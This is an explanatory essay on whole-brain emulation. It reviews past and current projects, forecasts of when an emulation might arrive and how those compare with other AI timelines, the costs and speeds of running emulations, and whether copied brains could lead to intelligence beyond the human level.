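The best-known attempt to build a detailed model of a mammalian brain began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. In 2009 he said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project's most famous result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A rat's whole brain has about 200 million neurons, more than 6,000 times as many.

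Blue Brain's neurons had realistic shapes and ion channels, so they were far more detailed than those in the fly model. But the team had no map of the connections in any one rat, so its software placed neurons according to measurements from many animals and synapses according to rules. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in experiments, although it could not show what a particular rat had learned. Blue Brain ended in 2024 after producing a large collection of data and software, but no model of a whole human brain.

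Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 to simulate the human brain within a decade. In *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*, Grant puts its planned cost at $1.6 billion and reports that more than 250 researchers signed an open letter criticizing how it was run. They said the project was "not on course" and threatened not to apply for its funding. After a review, the project changed its leadership and focused more on tools that other scientists could use.

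The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, but it produced detailed brain atlases, computers designed to run model neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for data and models. One group of researchers used scans of people with epilepsy to build a simplified model of each patient's brain. Unlike the fly model, these models are tailored to individuals, but they represent whole brain regions rather than neurons. They can still help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start.

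Stanford University announced a new attempt to model the brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), private donors are paying for researchers to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The researchers will train an AI model on the data. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes two kinds of scan: one uses a powerful form of MRI to locate activity to within about a millimetre, and the other uses magnetic sensors to track changes over thousandths of a second. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, then describe them and answer questions from memory.

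The project will test its model on unfamiliar conditions and on data from other laboratories, and compare it with simpler models. These are sensible tests of prediction, but the scans average the activity of many neurons, and different patterns can produce the same average. Two neurons firing 10 and 0 times per second have the same average as two neurons each firing 5 times per second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider such scans too coarse for emulation.

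Stanford researchers propose that a model that has to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal finer detail than either scan can show, and might even rival recordings from inside the brain. The extra data could rule out some possible patterns of brain activity, but nobody knows whether it would rule out enough. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with electrode recordings from people who need brain surgery.

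The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. The name "digital twin" may also be an overstatement. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses the term only for a model of one person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. A model trained on 100 people might predict how a typical brain responds to a film, but not what any of those people remembers.

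Meta, Neuralink and others have released or started building similar models. Brunton and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that more data will keep improving the models' predictions, as it did for language models.

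## Is copying the brain a realistic route to intelligence beyond the human level?

Nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain, so a copy of a human brain is not imminent. Whether copying is a realistic way to surpass human intelligence depends on how long it would take compared with building other kinds of AI, and on whether a copy could become more intelligent than the person it came from.

### When could a copy exist?

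The most explicit forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertainty by picking a random value for each unknown, calculating the result and repeating this many times. Sandberg assumes that emulating a human brain takes a fast enough computer at an affordable price, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when the last of these does:

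arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Each run of the program sets the three dates like this:

- Hardware: the program picks a level of detail, usually close to level 5 in the 2008 roadmap, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds the year when that budget will buy enough speed, using a curve that follows past progress in computing but eventually levels off.
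- Scanning: serious research begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take another ten.
- Neuroscience: work on interpreting the scans begins at the same time, but how long it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Suppose that in one run the hardware is ready in 2050 and research begins in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 35, so the emulation arrives in 2065. In that run, faster computers would not bring the date forward, because the neuroscience finishes last.

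Sandberg generated 100,000 runs, then tried other assumptions about computing. The dates in the table cover only the runs in which emulation eventually succeeds.

| Assumption about computing | Median date | Middle half of the dates | Runs in which computers never become good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off (main version) | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Progress levels off (older data) | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
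| Progress continues at its long-term rate | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

More than half of the runs in the second row never produce an emulation, so the median over all of its runs is "never", even though the row looks the most optimistic. In the main version, the median over all runs falls between 2064 and 2080. Every version assumes that the neuroscience problem can be solved.

The levelling off is the most doubtful assumption. It implies that the price of computing may soon stop falling for good, perhaps while an artificial brain still costs far more to run than a biological one. Computing has physical limits, but there is little reason to expect prices to stop falling so early. Sandberg says readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses.

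Sufficiently fast computers were the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the main version's runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares may be out of date, because newer estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate neurons with ion channels are at least a thousand times lower than the roadmap's figure for level 5. If those simpler models are good enough, the date depends mainly on neuroscience, which Sandberg considers the hardest part to estimate.

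An emulation would also be harder to predict. If computing power is the last obstacle, researchers will emulate small animals years before they can emulate a person. But if the last obstacle is neuroscience, one discovery could suddenly make emulation possible after decades of apparent failure.

Schons gives somewhat earlier dates. He thinks the first human brain will probably run on a computer within "the next few decades", and that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, is possible in three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years, which could delay it until the late 2090s. It would be a generic brain rather than a particular person's,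 because researchers will probably have to combine data from many people.

The two forecasts overlap, but they are not independent, because Sandberg contributed to the 2025 report that Schons led.

### Will other kinds of AI arrive first?

Most forecasts of human-level AI by any method are earlier, though they use different standards. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would match people in one profession. In July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car.

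The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported slower expectations in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Their expectations are slower partly because the definition of AGI is demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks its median expert is underestimating progress.

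Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is close to the experts' median date for AGI, but his less optimistic dates are decades later. Emulation is therefore likely to come first only if emulation research goes unusually well and other AI progresses slowly.

Research on the brain has far fewer resources than AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Press & Media* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year. That figure must use a narrow definition, because the US government's BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion, or 1,450 times the $0.5 billion estimate, on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft,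 Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

Brain emulation's slow progress is partly the result of funding choices, and more money would speed it up. But a field of 500 people could not immediately make good use of hundreds of billions of dollars, because it takes years to train people to prepare brain tissue and record from living animals, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

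### Could AI then speed up emulation?

If AI reaches the human level before anyone copies the brain, it could help with the copying. AI tools already trace neurons much faster than people can, and better ones could design experiments and write the software for brain models. Schons doubts that the whole project will speed up by as much, because many of the slowest steps involve handling living or preserved tissue.

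Suppose a project needs 15 years of analysis and 10 years of laboratory work, one after the other. If AI does the analysis 100 times faster, the total falls from 25 years to a little over 10. Making the analysis a million times faster instead would save less than two more months.

More microscopes and robots could shorten the laboratory work too, but some of it is waiting. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature. Researchers have to observe a synapse for a day to learn how it changes over a day, and current methods of mapping synapses destroy the tissue. They would also want to copy at least one mouse before trying a person, since a scan that missed an important molecule would be useless and could not be repeated on the same brain.

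On a very favourable schedule, learning the rules by which neurons change might take 3 to 12 months, copying and testing a mouse brain 2 to 4 months, and mapping a human brain another 2 to 4. The total is 7 to 20 months, with no allowance for failures. A human emulation might therefore follow soon after very capable AI, but it would be a product of that AI rather than the way people created it.

By then, emulations might not be worth using for most intellectual work. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would take about 20,000 graphics processors. If each costs $2 an hour to rent, running an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, even at normal speed. That is 200 times the cost of a human specialist who charges $200 an hour. If a leading language model needs 16 of these processors, the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 copies of the language model.

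Computing costs may fall, and researchers may find simpler models that work just as well. If the cost of an emulation halved every two years, it would match the specialist's fee in about 15 years. But cheaper processors would also make other AI systems cheaper, so an emulation would still have to offer something those systems could not.

### Reasons to copy the brain anyway

The strongest case for emulation is scientific. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) presents it as a way to study how neurological diseases arise, how thought develops, and how evolution solved hard computational problems. Scientists could stop an emulation, change one synapse and run it again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a living brain. Schons adds that in research on mental illness, for example, they could try some experiments on a computer before using animals or patients. These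 benefits don't depend on emulation arriving before other AI, and many would come from accurate copies of fly and mouse brains.

Another argument for copying the brain is that it may be safer. An emulated person would begin with human values, whereas developers have to instil values in other AI systems and may fail. Schons originally studied the subject for this reason. He thought that transferring human thought and behaviour into AI might make it act more as people want, but he has become less certain because AI is developing so quickly.

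A small dose of a drug can change someone's judgment and personality, and small errors in the rules for how an emulation's synapses change could do the same. The emulation might seem normal for an hour but become a different person over a month. Even a perfect copy with human values might still act badly, because it would face a situation that no human has experienced, perhaps with many duplicates of itself and great power over other people.

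If current methods of building AI reach a limit that nobody can overcome, copying the brain would offer another route, although it might take most of the century.

### Could partial copies speed up other AI?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic oppose emulation research because of what it might produce along the way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers will learn to reproduce some parts of the brain long before they can reproduce the whole.
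2. Some of those parts help to make people intelligent, such as the rules by which the cortex learns.
3. AI developers could use these parts in other systems without copying the rest of the brain.
4. Emulation research will therefore make AI more powerful before it can deliver any safety benefit from human values.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since researchers already have partial models of worms and flies. Filling the gaps with machine learning, as many researchers do, could make the problem worse. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to work like a human brain, so the model may become more capable without becoming more like a human brain.

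The third premise is less certain. AI developers have borrowed from neuroscience before, but the recent progress of language models drew little on neuroscience. A wiring map does not show how a brain learns, and a developer might get nothing useful from it. Small laboratories have also studied pieces of cortex in great detail for decades, so if such data were enough to reveal the cortex's learning rules, what is needed might already be public.

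The risk also depends on which part of the brain researchers study. A map of the circuits behind hunger, fear and affection might help explain why people care about one another but add little to what AI systems can do. Learning how the cortex solves unfamiliar problems could be much more useful to AI developers. Few people do emulation research, so it probably has a small effect on the overall pace of AI progress, but one important discovery could change that.

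The two objections to emulation also weaken each other. If AI developers can learn little from the brain, partial copies are unlikely to be dangerous. But if partial copies would greatly improve AI, brain research is more relevant to reaching human-level intelligence than the comparison of forecasts suggests.

### Running a copy faster

A successful copy of a brain would match one person's intelligence, but its owner could do things with it that nobody can do with a biological brain, such as running it faster.

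A copy of a brain running at 100 times normal speed would do a year of thinking in 3.65 days. Sandberg notes that the computing power needed rises in proportion to the speed. If a copy needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run at normal speed, it needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run 100 times faster. The total computation for the year of thinking is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at either speed.

The real requirement would probably be higher, because adding processors doesn't make messages travel faster between them. At 100 times normal speed, a simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has a millionth of a second for each step, which is about how long a message between two computers takes. Sending spikes early, as CerebroSim does, would gain only a little more time.

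Current simulations are far from such speeds. Schons describes one from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. They inferred the wiring from a brain scan and used only about 600 synapses per neuron. Even this simplified model would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times normal speed.

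Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, uses the term "speed superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. The disagreement is partly about words. A fast copy would do far better than the original on any test with a time limit, and *A Definition of AGI* includes speed among its ten abilities. But extra time helps only with problems that a mind can eventually solve, so a mouse's brain running a million times faster would still not learn to read.

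Speed also helps less when the work depends on the outside world. An emulated chemist running at 100 times human speed would experience a week-long experiment as a wait of 100 weeks, or nearly two years. A mathematician could work without such interruptions.

Some early writers thought that speed could feed on itself. Chalmers traces this idea, the "speed explosion", to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose human-level machines take two years to design computers that are twice as fast, and then move onto those computers. The next design takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

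2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, the machines become infinitely fast within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, though they may allow speeds far beyond the brain's. Manufacturing would also slow the process. If each new computer takes a year to build, ten generations take more than ten years, however fast the designers think.

### Making many copies

An emulation is a file, so anyone with enough hardware can duplicate it. Raising and training an engineer takes decades, but a copy of an emulated engineer would have the same skills immediately. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which most workers are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, typically running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain.

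How suddenly this could happen depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg thinks emulations start to compete with human workers when they cost roughly $1 million each. In his model, if neuroscience or scanning is the last obstacle, computers may be so cheap by then that $1 million buys thousands of emulations or more. If computers are the last obstacle, the first project might spend up to $1 billion on a single emulation.

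A thousand copies could do much more work than one person, but they might all make the same mistakes. Suppose three people each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. Three copies that always agree will still be right only 80% of the time. Copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, and a team could include copies of several people. Such a team might outperform any individual, as large groups of scientists already do, even if no member were more intelligent than a human.

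### Why a better copy is not a more intelligent one

Chalmers argues that machines will surpass the most intelligent human soon after AI reaches the human level. His argument relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent ones.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. The standard method is biological reproduction, and Chalmers remarks that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. He doubts that brain emulation is extendible either. If the original person scores 100 on some test, an inaccurate copy might score 70, a better one 95 and a perfect one 100, with no errors left to correct. Developers could copy someone who scores 150 instead, but they would soon run out of more able people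 to copy.

Machine learning has no such obvious stopping point. Developers who train a system to the human level can try a better learning algorithm, a larger network or more training, though they may get diminishing returns. Chalmers expects no obvious stopping point for artificial evolution or for programs that people write directly, either.

An emulation's developers could also edit it. They might add neurons, strengthen its memory or connect it to other software, and if something went wrong, they could restore an earlier version. But they would have to know which changes help. Doubling the strength of every synapse, for example, would probably cause something like a seizure. Even a useful change could have side effects, because the brain's parts developed together and depend on one another.

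Understanding therefore matters more for surpassing human intelligence by this route than for matching it. Translation rules and knowledge of the components might be enough to copy a brain, but they do not show how to improve one. Designing a better memory, for example, would require at least some understanding of how the existing one works. So claim 3 of the common argument has some force, but only for attempts to surpass human intelligence by redesigning a copied brain.

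### Improvement without understanding

Developers could improve a copied brain without knowing why a change helped. They could make random changes to many copies, test them all and keep the best, much as evolution does.

Suppose one change in 1,000 makes an emulation 1% more able and the rest are useless or harmful. If the developers test 1,000 altered copies at a time, the chance that at least one is better is:

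1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

When a round produces any improvements, the researchers keep one and start the next round from that copy. If each improvement makes the emulation 1% more able, making it 50% more able takes 41 improvements, since 1.01⁴¹ ≈ 1.5. With a 63% chance of success in each round, this takes about 65 rounds, or nearly five and a half years if each round lasts a month.

The search would take a reasonable amount of time, but it would cost about $1.9 trillion if each copy needed 20,000 processors at $2 per processor per hour. It could cost far less if developers first tried their changes on small pieces of the brain, or far more if helpful changes were rarer than one in 1,000. The estimate also depends on improvements continuing to add up. Evolution may already have found most of the easy ones, although a computer may allow others because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run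 on 20 watts.

A month may also be too short to reveal a change that slowly damages someone's memory or personality. If emulations are conscious, the search would mean creating tens of thousands of people, many of them impaired, and discarding nearly all of them.

This kind of search starts with a copied brain, but the improvement comes from artificial evolution, which Chalmers already counts as extendible. He concludes that emulation needs to be combined with another method to produce intelligence beyond the human level.

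Emulated researchers could look for that other method. If 1,000 copies of a good scientist ran at ten times normal speed, they would do 10,000 years of work in a year, about 20 times as much as everyone now working on emulation. They could also study their own brains in more detail than any neuroscientist can today. Chalmers thinks emulation would likely soon lead to an extendible method through this kind of help, even if emulation is not one itself.

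These researchers might, however, work on machine learning instead of improving the brain, because machine learning programs are easier to change and test. They would matter most if emulation arrived before other AI could do the same research. Otherwise, they would compete with systems that were already doing it, probably at a much lower cost.
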